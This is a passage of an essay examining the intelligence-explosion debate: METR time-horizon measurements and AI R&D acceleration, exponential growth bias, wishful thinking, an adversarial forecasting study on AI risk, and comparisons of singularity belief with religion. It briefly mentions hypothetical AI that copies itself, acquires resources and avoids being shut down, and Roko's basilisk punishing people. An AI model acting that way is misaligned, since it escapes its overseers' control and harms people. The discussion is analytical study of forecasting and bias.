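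The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler 2026) recalculates the horizons, allowing for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) reanalyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so equal steps on METR's chart are not equally hard. But the easy stretch ends at about half an hour, so it can't explain the growth since March 2025.

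METR's figures are strong evidence that AI models can do much longer software tasks than before, and that this ability was still growing quickly in late 2026. An intelligence explosion also requires that the trend extend to work whose results are hard to check, that better AI speed up AI research as a whole, and that each round of improvement make the next at least as productive.

Evidence on the first requirement is mixed. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can train on the result. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of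 them useful. But Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

AI agents seem to perform less well on work inside AI companies than on METR's tests. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks in one area. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared company data with extrapolations of METR's trend, using a stricter standard of 80 percent success. The extrapolated horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which Naam calculated to be 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, putting the companies' horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. The gap is a good reason not to treat METR's hours as hours of ordinary work. But it may exaggerate the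 models' weakness, because no agent could reach 80 percent if more than a fifth of the tasks people give it are impossible or badly described.

The best evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with results from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,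 so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

Even a confirmed doubling of research speed would not show that the acceleration compounds. If AI made research twice as fast and the speed stayed there, progress would follow a steeper exponential, but an explosion requires the speed to keep rising. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. The forecast depends on that disputed condition, and an advocate who quotes only the date leaves it out.

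In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson divided the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor produces more research, and more research produces better AI. He found the first link much stronger than he had expected and the last a little stronger. The middle one worried him most, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. A doubling in speed without a matching acceleration in computing power is evidence that computing power is not yet holding everything back, though it might later. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. Davidson considered an intelligence explosion moderately more likely than before but thought it "still could go either way".

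### Declaring a plateau too early

Doubters make a matching mistake when they announce that a curve has flattened before it has. All growth ends eventually, but that is not evidence that it is ending now. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. AI models still have some of the weaknesses he described, such as unreliability, but their abilities have grown enormously since then. METR rejects an S-curve for time horizons because the data show no slowing. Its researchers add that when only the early part of an S-curve is visible, tiny changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

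A plateau can also result from the test itself. Scores can't exceed 100 percent, so they level off when a test becomes too easy, even if the models are still improving. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives one model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimates this uncertain for several models could appear to show a plateau or a sudden leap, but either would be weak evidence that the trend had changed.

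Naam argues that progress on real work is much slower than forecast, partly on the grounds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence of a long-term trend, as were two measurements of brain-computer links. The case against the forecasts would be much stronger if the doubling time lengthened over several generations of models, on tests that still included many tasks none of them could do.

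## Experiments on bias in believers and doubters

People who look at the same growth curve often disagree about where it leads, and each side has a psychological explanation for the other's answer. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that most long-range forecasts greatly underestimate future change because people take an "intuitive linear view" of progress, assuming that the coming decades will bring roughly as much change as the last ones did. Yudkowsky added that people reject a strange future merely because it sounds absurd. Doubters answer that advocates believe in a singularity because they hope for it or dread it. Psychologists have tested most of these tendencies, but hardly ever on forecasts about AI.

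### Thinking in straight lines

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an invented pollution index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked for an intuitive estimate of its value five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer is about 22,000. Someone who added the latest yearly increase, 93, five more times would get 613. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90 percent of the participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. Psychologists call this error exponential growth bias.

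Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, described the typical answer as an exponential curve rather than a straight line, but with less than a fifth of the true exponent. Someone who used a full fifth of the exponent would continue the pollution series at 22 percent growth a year and end up at about 400. Participants did even worse with graphs than with numbers, and more data points did not help.

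People extrapolated exponential series much better when the numbers were falling than when they were rising. In Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), about a quarter of the people who saw decreasing numbers extrapolated them correctly. An advocate who wants an audience to appreciate Moore's law might therefore do better to show the falling price of a calculation than the rising number of calculations per dollar.

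In March 2020, as coronavirus cases were growing exponentially, Lammers and colleagues asked Americans to estimate the number of cases on each of the previous five days. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports that people guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent. In another of the team's experiments, working through the arithmetic in steps greatly reduced the error, according to *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, which describes a repetition of the study with political science students.

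The type of chart also affects how people extrapolate growth. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. They extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves when the data were noisy. The error was smaller when they knew more mathematics or the vertical axis was logarithmic. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a study of 122 people, predictions from logarithmic charts were close to correct. Kurzweil's charts usually have logarithmic axes, so a reader who extends their trends in a straight line will predict continued exponential growth, as he does.

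Education and awareness of the bias offer limited protection against it. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found the bias in a group of 227 university students, including students who had heard of it. People also greatly overestimate how accurate their answers are, according to *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, and a calculator removes only arithmetic errors. Advocates presumably have the same bias, even if they write about it.

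The effect is large and researchers have found it repeatedly, but none of these experiments asked for a forecast about AI. In most of them, the experimenters chose the curve, so the right answer was whatever continued growth would produce. A real forecaster also has to judge whether the growth will continue. If an outbreak of 25,000 cases kept doubling every three days, it would exceed the world's population within two months. Someone who predicted far fewer cases might have misjudged exponential growth or might have understood that epidemics slow down, and researchers could not tell which from the prediction alone.

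The record of AI forecasts doesn't fit a general bias toward caution either. If everybody underestimated exponential growth, Herbert Simon and I. J. Good should have predicted thinking machines too late, but they predicted them too early. The forecasters who gave AI little chance of a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad were too cautious, as Kurzweil would expect. But they might have known the growth rate and thought that mathematical proof required something besides growth.

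### What sounds absurd

Yudkowsky used the term "absurdity heuristic" for the habit of judging a claim improbable because it is unlike anything familiar. The habit is useful because most claims that sound absurd are false, as in the example of the 100 radical predictions. It misleads people when an event is unfamiliar for a reason other than improbability, such as never having been possible before.

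One experiment suggests that this kind of judgment can mislead people in both directions. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The typical estimate for this combination was about three times as high, although it cannot be more likely than a break in relations alone.

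The break seemed far-fetched when stated without explanation, and a plausible cause made it easier to believe. Similarly, a doubter who hears only "machines will soon outgrow us" may give the claim too little credence, and a reader who has just finished a detailed scenario of how it happens may give it too much. However, the experiment was about diplomacy, and the effect may not be the same size for AI.

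### Hoping and fearing

Wishful thinking is easiest to study when researchers can control what people want. In *Wishful Thinking* (2011), the economist Guy Mayraz showed people charts of past wheat prices and paid them for predicting a later price accurately. He told some of them that they were farmers, who would also earn more if the price was high, and others that they were bakers, who would earn more if it was low. Farmers predicted higher prices than bakers. Larger payments for accuracy didn't shrink the difference, and it was greater where people were less certain. A forecast of a singularity is also an extrapolation under great uncertainty, so the experiment gives doubters some reason to suspect wishful thinking.

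Feedback doesn't always remove the bias. For *Hope Over Experience* (2011), Massey, Simmons and Armor collected weekly predictions from American football fans throughout the 2008 season. The fans were as overoptimistic about their favorite teams after four months as after four weeks, even though they saw the results every week and could earn money for accuracy.

Wishful thinking is a less reliable effect than is commonly believed. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed the experiments. When people guessed whether the next card drawn from a deck would be marked, they said "marked" more often if a marked card would win them something. There was much weaker evidence that desire changed the probabilities they stated. Actual AI forecasts also show little sign of the Maes-Garreau law, the pattern in which forecasters predict a rescue just within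 their own lifetimes.

Fear, like hope, seems to push beliefs toward the more pleasant conclusion. Engelmann and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, found that people were worse at recognizing a pattern if it meant they might receive an electric shock. This fits Turing's "heads in the sand" suspicion that people doubt machines could think because they dread the consequences, although explaining why people doubt a singularity is not evidence that one will happen. The finding is harder to square with the charge that advocates believe in a singularity because they dread it, since dread should have made them doubt it. A doubter who attributes Kurzweil's belief to hope and Yudkowsky's to fear could explain any belief this way, and needs separate evidence for each explanation.

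### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, came closer to testing people's beliefs about AI itself. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization, by 2100. The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

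For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The estimates barely moved:

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The debate contributed little to even this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned learning something about how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

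Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the two groups had not simply misunderstood each other, because each could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years also did not explain much of the disagreement. The best question they found for narrowing it was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 1.2 percentage points.

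The groups disagreed more about the longer term, although both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would surpass people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450. They also disagreed about whether AI would develop goals that endangered people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

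These differences reflected more general ones. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. Skeptics thought many things must go wrong for humanity to perish, while concerned participants thought many must go right for it to survive. If experts chosen by the concerned group agreed on a theoretical solution to controlling AI, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25 to 2 percent, while the median skeptic wouldn't change theirs.

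The skeptics' assumption of slow change resembles Kurzweil's intuitive linear view, but the study did not establish that the assumption was an error, and it may be a sound generalization from history. Rosenberg and colleagues left open how much of the disagreement came from explicit reasoning and how much from worldviews or motives. They had picked 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so the results may not hold for advocates and doubters in general. The study was also about the risk of catastrophe rather than a singularity as such, so someone who expected a singularity but thought it would go well could belong with the skeptics.

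One skeptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* said that the concerned group imagined disasters far more easily than harmless futures, and called this a "bias towards catastrophe". A reader commenting on the report argued that people who work on AI safety have more at stake, because being right would make them among the most important people in history, whereas superforecasters lose little by admitting a mistake. But superforecasters have built their reputations partly on resisting dramatic predictions, which could bias them the other way.

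Another reader suggested that researchers could check whether the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments on every subject or only about AI. Those who trust them on every subject have a general method, which may be good or bad, while those who trust them only about AI may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to.

### When a bias is a fair argument

In *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), Scott Alexander explained why accusations of bias usually fail to settle a dispute. He wrote that people can think of biases that favor either answer to any question. For example, supporters of a moon colony may have watched too much science fiction, and opponents may dislike technology. People also notice the biases that hurt their own side and overlook the rest. In one experiment, pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian viewers each thought a video meant to be neutral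 favored the other side.

It is often unclear whether having a stake in a question makes someone less reliable or better informed. AI researchers have money and prestige invested in AI, but they also know more about it than most people. Someone arguing about the singularity can point to the researchers' stake when they disagree with him and to their knowledge when they agree.

People can also question the motives behind an argument instead of answering it. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) criticizes an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed scientists' warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and suggested that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies attract investment. The companies may well benefit, but that has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

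Alexander made exceptions for a bias that is surprising, one whose size has been measured, and one for which there is an unbiased alternative. For example, learning that a drug's maker paid for a study of it gives a reader good reason to look for an independent study. He also thought people should look for biases in themselves, since they can respond by seeking out the best arguments on the other side.

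The importance of exponential growth bias to arguments about the singularity depends mostly on how large the bias is and whether it affects one side more than the other. Suppose that in 2026 an advocate expects superhuman AI in 2045 and a doubter expects it in 2100, and that the bias makes people overestimate such waits by half. If only the doubter has the bias, the corrected date is about 2075, and nearly half of the disagreement disappears. If both have it, the corrected dates are about 2039 and 2075, still 36 years apart. Even a correctly measured average would not show that this doubter was wrong, because some people in every experiment got the answer right, and the doubter may have reasons unrelated to growth curves.

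A difference between the two sides' forecasts does not by itself show that either side is biased. AGI researchers give earlier dates than other AI researchers, but nobody can say which group is mistaken until the outcome is known. To detect bias, researchers would have to compare advocates' and doubters' forecasts on many related questions that have already been settled, such as when AI would pass particular tests. A single question, such as the one about the Olympiad, provides very little evidence.

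Political psychologists have tested whether one political side changes its beliefs less than the other in response to evidence. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, rigidity-of-extremes, or symmetry* (Bowes, 2025) describes two such studies of 6,181 people in the United States. Researchers who disagreed about the answer worked together and registered their plans in advance. The same design would suit the singularity debate. Advocates and doubters could agree beforehand how much a new measurement of AI progress should change people's beliefs, then see whose beliefs it changed.

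## The comparison with religion

Many doubters explain belief in a singularity by calling it a religion expressed in technical terms. The belief clearly resembles religious ones. Believers expect history as we know it to end within the lifetime of many people now alive. They expect a mind of godlike power to appear and either save humanity or destroy it. They believe the saved will never grow old or die, and that the machines may even raise the dead.

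Scaruffi writes in *Intelligence is not Artificial* that traditional religions could offer only a god's mercy as a remedy for death, while the new technological religion offers a remedy on Earth and may become the faith of the largely atheistic world of high technology. This makes the objection much stronger because it supplies a motive for belief. People who badly want to escape death, and no longer expect God to save them, might well welcome a scientific-sounding promise of immortality even if the evidence for it were poor.

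The comparison also has a mocking name, "the rapture of the nerds". Many American evangelicals expect the Rapture, in which Christ takes living believers up to heaven. A character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", and in 2012 Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross published a comic novel titled *The Rapture of the Nerds*. In an earlier essay on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, Doctorow called Stross "the mad antipope of the Singularity" and warned that their stories had about as much to do with futurism as romance novels have with love. The joke is not an argument, though it shows that even people who enjoyed the idea noticed its resemblance to religion.

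### Heaven in the texts

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books on AI with ancient apocalyptic writings. Geraci and Robinson summarize his conclusion that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec borrow their structure from Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. In both kinds of writing, people feel trapped in a flawed world and look forward to a perfect one, where they will live forever in new bodies. The ancient writers trusted God to bring that world about, while the modern ones trust evolution. Geraci called this outlook "Apocalyptic AI". He also interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the online world Second Life, and argued that the outlook had influenced research funding and how some users thought about their virtual lives.

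Geraci's reading is good evidence about how Moravec and Kurzweil write, but much weaker evidence about advocates in general, because these two write more about immortality than most. I. J. Good's 1965 paper contains the whole idea of an intelligence explosion but no resurrection or eternal life. The likeness to Christianity is also incomplete. Noreen Herzfeld, a scholar whom Geraci and Robinson discuss, found advocates of a posthuman future at odds with most of what Christianity promises.

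The philosopher Diane Proudfoot asked whether the promises make sense. Her chapter in a 2012 volume edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, *Singularity Hypotheses*, compares what she calls "techno-supernaturalism" with older beliefs:

| Religious belief | Technological counterpart |
|---|---|
| Saint Paul: a spiritual body replaces the physical one | Frank Tipler: a simulated body that never dies |
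| God raises the dead | Moravec: superintelligent machines reconstruct dead people |
| Maimonides: nobody on Earth can comprehend the bliss of the next world | Nick Bostrom: posthuman joy lies beyond human imagination |
| God creates humanity | Kurzweil: people fill the universe with intelligence until it "wakes up" |

Proudfoot mainly criticizes the claim that people could survive death as software. Kurzweil and Moravec hold that a person is a pattern of information, so whatever continues the pattern is the same person. But two computers could run copies of the same woman's pattern. If each copy is that woman, the copies must also be the same person as each other, yet one could be on Mars while the other is on Earth. An advocate might reply that she survives only when there is a single copy. Proudfoot answers that if a copy would be a mere duplicate when a second one existed, it is a mere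 duplicate even without the second.

Proudfoot also asks why superintelligent machines would resurrect anybody. The physicist Tipler suggested that they would feel obliged to honor their "ultimate parents". She replies that this is a human attitude, and that the machines might feel no more obligation to people than people feel to millipedes. She thinks such guesses are as hard to justify as guesses about what God wants.

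These are serious problems for anyone who promises an afterlife in a computer, but they do little to weaken the prediction that machines will surpass people. Proudfoot says in a footnote that her analysis does not refute that prediction. In the published reply, Francis Heylighen agreed with her about the parallels but accused her of "analytic nitpicking" over identity, arguing that scientists seldom care about such fine distinctions. That seems too dismissive, because someone deciding whether to let a machine replace their brain would care a great deal about whether they would survive.

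### Three conclusions from one resemblance

Doubters compare belief in the singularity to religion to argue that the belief is false, that its popularity is poor evidence for it, or that believers ignore evidence. Each conclusion needs different support, and the resemblance alone doesn't establish any of them.

Calling belief in the singularity false merely because it resembles a religion, or grew out of one, is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the idea partly because it sounded like the biblical creation, but later observations supported a hot, dense beginning.

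A more careful doubter could treat the resemblance as statistical evidence, as taw did by grouping the singularity with failed prophecies. But most of those prophecies were revelations with no technical argument behind them. The doubter would need to show that among predictions with similar technical support, the ones that sound religious come true less often. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, which would also have to account for religions having already promised nearly everything people want most, including health, long life and an end to drudgery. Any invention that delivered one of these on a large scale would resemble a religious promise, so a correct prediction of it would sound religious too.

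The conclusion that popularity is poor evidence relies on a debunking argument, which holds that people came to a belief through causes that have nothing to do with whether it is true. Such arguments can be sound. Suppose 30 percent of engineers would believe in a singularity if one were coming and 10 percent if none were, which gives an engineer's belief a likelihood ratio of 3. Now suppose a longing for immortality persuades another 20 percent in either case. The figures become 50 and 30 percent, and the ratio drops to about 1.7. As with doubt that comes from fear, the ratio gets closer to 1 as longing explains more of the belief.

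A doubter who attributes belief in the singularity to a religious longing has to show that the longing causes the belief. Proudfoot points to terror management theory, according to which people manage their fear of death by believing in immortality and in powerful protectors. That makes the explanation plausible, but she offers no measurements of advocates, and the dates they predict show almost no sign of being fitted to their own lifespans. The theory also explains Kurzweil's belief much better than it explains the beliefs of people who expect machines to kill everyone.

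Even a successful debunking argument lowers trust only in the believers' opinion, not in evidence that outsiders can check. Such arguments can also apply to doubters. Dembski's *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction* describes human-level AI as an idol whose worshippers "reduce humans to machines", and connects it with a wish to dethrone God. A reader could suspect that Dembski's religion makes him doubt that such machines are possible. That would be a reason to give his bare opinion less weight, but he also promises an argument against them, which needs an answer.

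Testing the charge that believers ignore evidence requires records of what they believed before and after learning something relevant. Advocates do sometimes accept corrections, as Sotala did when Grace found the error in his paper on AI forecasts. But admitting a spreadsheet mistake is much easier than giving up a belief one has built a career on. In the eight-week debate about AI risk, neither side's estimates changed much, which may reflect stubbornness on both sides.

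### The charge of fideism

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello tried to show that belief in a singularity is a kind of faith without relying on any resemblance in style. In another chapter of the volume edited by Eden and colleagues, they call the belief fideistic, meaning that people hold it on faith, without adequate argument. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. A singularity would be momentous, nobody has seen one, and it does not lie in the immediate future. The miracles of Christianity are momentous, unseen and remote in time as well.
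2. There are only three bases for believing in such an event. A rationalist has a valid deductive argument whose premises are each at least probable. An empiricist relies on direct perception. A fideist believes with little or no evidence.
3. Nobody has perceived machines becoming superintelligent, so the belief has no empiricist basis.
4. The main argument for a singularity, which is Good's as restated by Chalmers, is valid, but its premises are not probable. The belief therefore has no rationalist basis.
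5. Only fideism is left.

Bringsjord and his co-authors say that a singularity might happen and that they do not consider it supernatural. They also give advocates a generous deadline of a century.

The first step proves very little on its own. A great earthquake in California some decades from now would also be momentous, unseen and remote, but geologists have good reason to expect one. Evidence about past earthquakes makes the premises of their forecast probable, which is enough for the forecast to count as rationalist under the second step. Evidence from past cases can support a forecast of a singularity in the same way, so the argument depends on whether the premises in the fourth step are probable.

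Chalmers's first premise is that there will be human-level AI. The three critics pointed out that human minds might compute things no ordinary computer can, in which case the premise could be false. This possibility makes the premise uncertain, but few advocates need it to be certain. To show that it was not even probable, the critics observed that in 2012 a sharp toddler could still outdo any machine at conversation. They added that no machine could reliably do a task set for students in an introductory course, writing a program from a mathematical description of a simple function. They admitted that this "isn't much of an argument".

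The three critics' other argument was that advocates never explain how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence. They did not think greater speed was enough. For example, they would not call aliens ultraintelligent for playing perfect chess by a method that people already know but lack the hardware to run.

Eden and colleagues printed replies from Michael Anissimov, an advocate, and Vernor Vinge. Anissimov objected that nothing in decades of cognitive science suggests that brains can do more than computers in principle, and he suspected the critics of wanting humans to be special. The objection is good, but the suspicion is another debunking argument and needs its own evidence. Vinge answered that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for an uncertain technology have to compare several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He did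 not mind if some of them had a little faith, since entrepreneurs without any would produce fewer failures but also fewer inventions. He thought software could probably already do the programming task, and he proposed defining superhuman intelligence as a machine that passes the Turing test and then runs much faster than a person.

Vinge's standard resolves the complaint about speed. A machine that did a good researcher's work a thousand times faster would finish a thousand years of research in one year. Its discoveries would matter much more than whether philosophers called it ultraintelligent.

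The critics' examples are also out of date. AI models now converse fluently, write large programs and prove theorems, so the first premise is far more probable than it was in 2012. The other two premises, that machines will surpass people and then build minds that far surpass themselves, are still in dispute. Someone who is certain of both may well be relying on faith, but considering them somewhat likely and citing measurements of how AI affects research is not fideism, even by the critics' definition.

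That definition is also too lenient, because it requires only that each premise be at least probable. The chances of Chalmers's three premises multiply, so all three together can be improbable even when each is probable. An advocate could therefore meet the rationalist standard and still be wrong to expect a singularity.

### What advocates answer

Proudfoot reports that Kurzweil has replied to the comparison by saying that his forecasts rest on scientific evidence, not faith, and that he finds transcendence in the material world. He also accuses traditional religions of excusing death, which he considers a tragedy, by claiming that it gives life meaning. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he conceded that his expectations resemble religious ones but wrote that he had not been looking for a substitute faith and had started studying technological trends to time his own inventions.

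If his account is accurate, it is some evidence against the claim that religious longing produced his belief. It does not make the forecasts any better, because an idea with respectable origins can still be wrong. An advocate who argues that the singularity is credible because engineers proposed it also commits the genetic fallacy.

In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview for Scientific American, Horgan suggested to Yudkowsky that the singularity was an escapist fantasy. Yudkowsky answered that psychoanalyzing people never works as a way to forecast facts. "Never" is a little strong, since learning that a witness took a bribe is a good reason to discount the testimony. But he is right that psychoanalyzing advocates cannot reveal how quickly machines will improve.

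The best answer to the religious comparison is that a resemblance between two stories is not evidence about the mechanisms behind them. Nobody can measure whether the Second Coming is getting closer, but researchers have begun to measure whether AI speeds up AI research. Doubters who expect that speedup to stall can look for the bottleneck, and advocates can say in advance what would count as one.

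However, this answer works well only for the prediction that machines will do research, which is the least religious of the advocates' promises and has the most evidence. It is weak for the resurrection of the dead, everlasting bliss and a conscious universe, because nobody has described a mechanism for these that anyone could test today. The comparison with religion is useful because it draws attention to the promises that most need separate support.

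Some advocates feel that the comparison cannot apply to them because they are atheists. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a study of singularity thought experiments as "implicit religion", describes communities that aim to perfect human rationality and deride religion, yet return to religious themes. Roko's basilisk, which a user of the forum LessWrong proposed in 2010, is a future superintelligence that might punish people who knew it was possible and did not help to build it. Its structure resembles that of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving could be infinite. Most people who heard of the basilisk rejected it, so it would be unfair to treat it as a creed, but it shows that atheists can reinvent a religious argument.

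Heylighen thought this was unsurprising, because even a firm atheist grows up surrounded by the idea of an afterlife and may try to reinterpret it scientifically. People who reject God can still fear death, wish to belong to a group or enjoy knowing a secret about the future, and these feelings could distort their judgment as easily as a believer's. Conversely, a devout engineer may assess a growth curve perfectly well.

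### The flood that never came

The most famous evidence that believers ignore failed predictions comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter studied followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that she received messages from extraterrestrials. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and flying saucers would rescue the faithful beforehand. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

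On the night before the predicted flood, Martin repeatedly sent her followers outside to meet the saucers, but none came. Early in the morning she announced a new message, that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, people who had avoided publicity now telephoned the newspapers and tried to win converts. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, under which people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they have done, and try to reduce it. In his view, followers who had given up jobs and reputations for the prophecy could not bear to drop it, so they sought reassurance by persuading others. The three psychologists suggested that the same process had helped to spread early Christianity.

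*When Prophecy Fails*, by Leon Festinger and two colleagues, claimed that believers can become more committed after a prophecy fails. Doubters of a singularity can easily apply this claim to advocates whose predicted dates have passed. But Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, concluded from newly unsealed notes in Festinger's papers that the book's main claims were false and that its authors knew it.

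The group had been seeking converts well before December. One of Martin's closest followers, the physician Charles Laughead, had announced the prophecy in a magazine in September, along with plans for a book of her teachings. Kelly also found that the psychologists described similar events differently depending on the date. A salesman of cemetery plots who called early in December heard about the prophecy for more than an hour, but they did not count the visit as a sign of active recruitment. They used the group's similar treatment of a sergeant on December 18 to illustrate its technique for winning converts.

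The observers also influenced what they were studying. The group treated Riecken as a spiritual authority called Brother Henry, and Martin told him that he was a favorite son of God. On the night the saucers failed to appear, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt to explain their absence and walked out. When he came back and declared that his doubts were gone, Martin brightened and wrote the message that became the center of the book. Another observer had invented a dream about a rescue from a flood, and Martin took it as independent confirmation of her prophecy.

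The group soon broke up. Martin told a magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up. Kelly checked 24 volumes of Martin's later teachings and found no defense of the prophecy or of the message that replaced it. Festinger also contradicted himself. The 1956 book described only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in Michigan as heavily committed, but a year later he wrote that a group of 25 to 30 had believed completely.

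The archival evidence is strong enough that nobody should still cite the book as proof that failure strengthens belief. Kelly overstates how quickly the belief ended, since the same notes show that after Christmas Martin still insisted aliens had hidden among the onlookers on Christmas Eve. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports the objections that some members' belief in UFOs deepened, and that one study's flaws do not refute the theory of cognitive dissonance. Both seem fair. Kelly accepts that Martin and the Laugheads kept believing in aliens, but points out that the question was whether they kept believing in this prophecy.

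Similarly, a singularity advocate who gives up a predicted date after it passes but still expects a singularity some day has responded reasonably to the evidence, since a missed date barely weakens the undated claim. It would be unreasonable to insist that the prediction had come true in some invisible way, or to become more confident because it had failed.

A reader quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* noted that, if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues saw their own bold prediction fail and responded by spreading their theory more vigorously, just as the theory predicts. But three researchers with careers to protect are no better a sample for testing the theory than one small UFO group.

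### How groups survive a failed date

Other researchers looked for the effect Festinger had described. Kelly lists a 1962 study of Pentecostals, a 1983 study of a Baha'i group and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses. None found that a failed prediction made believers recruit harder, and among the Witnesses recruitment fell.

Scholars of religion came to believe that groups usually survive failed prophecies. Melton argued in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985) that times of testing tend to strengthen religious groups. Kelly disputes this in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025). Groups that survive are much easier to find and study than groups that fall apart, so the known cases include too many survivors. Also, of Melton's five examples of survival, two groups had disintegrated immediately, one had lost many members, and the fate of another could not be verified.

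Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, argues that neither biblical scholars nor the Jehovah's Witnesses' organization understands prophecy as a prediction that can simply fail. This may explain how some groups cope with a missed date, but it would not excuse a missed date by Kurzweil or Vinge, who offered their dates as forecasts and asked people to judge them that way.

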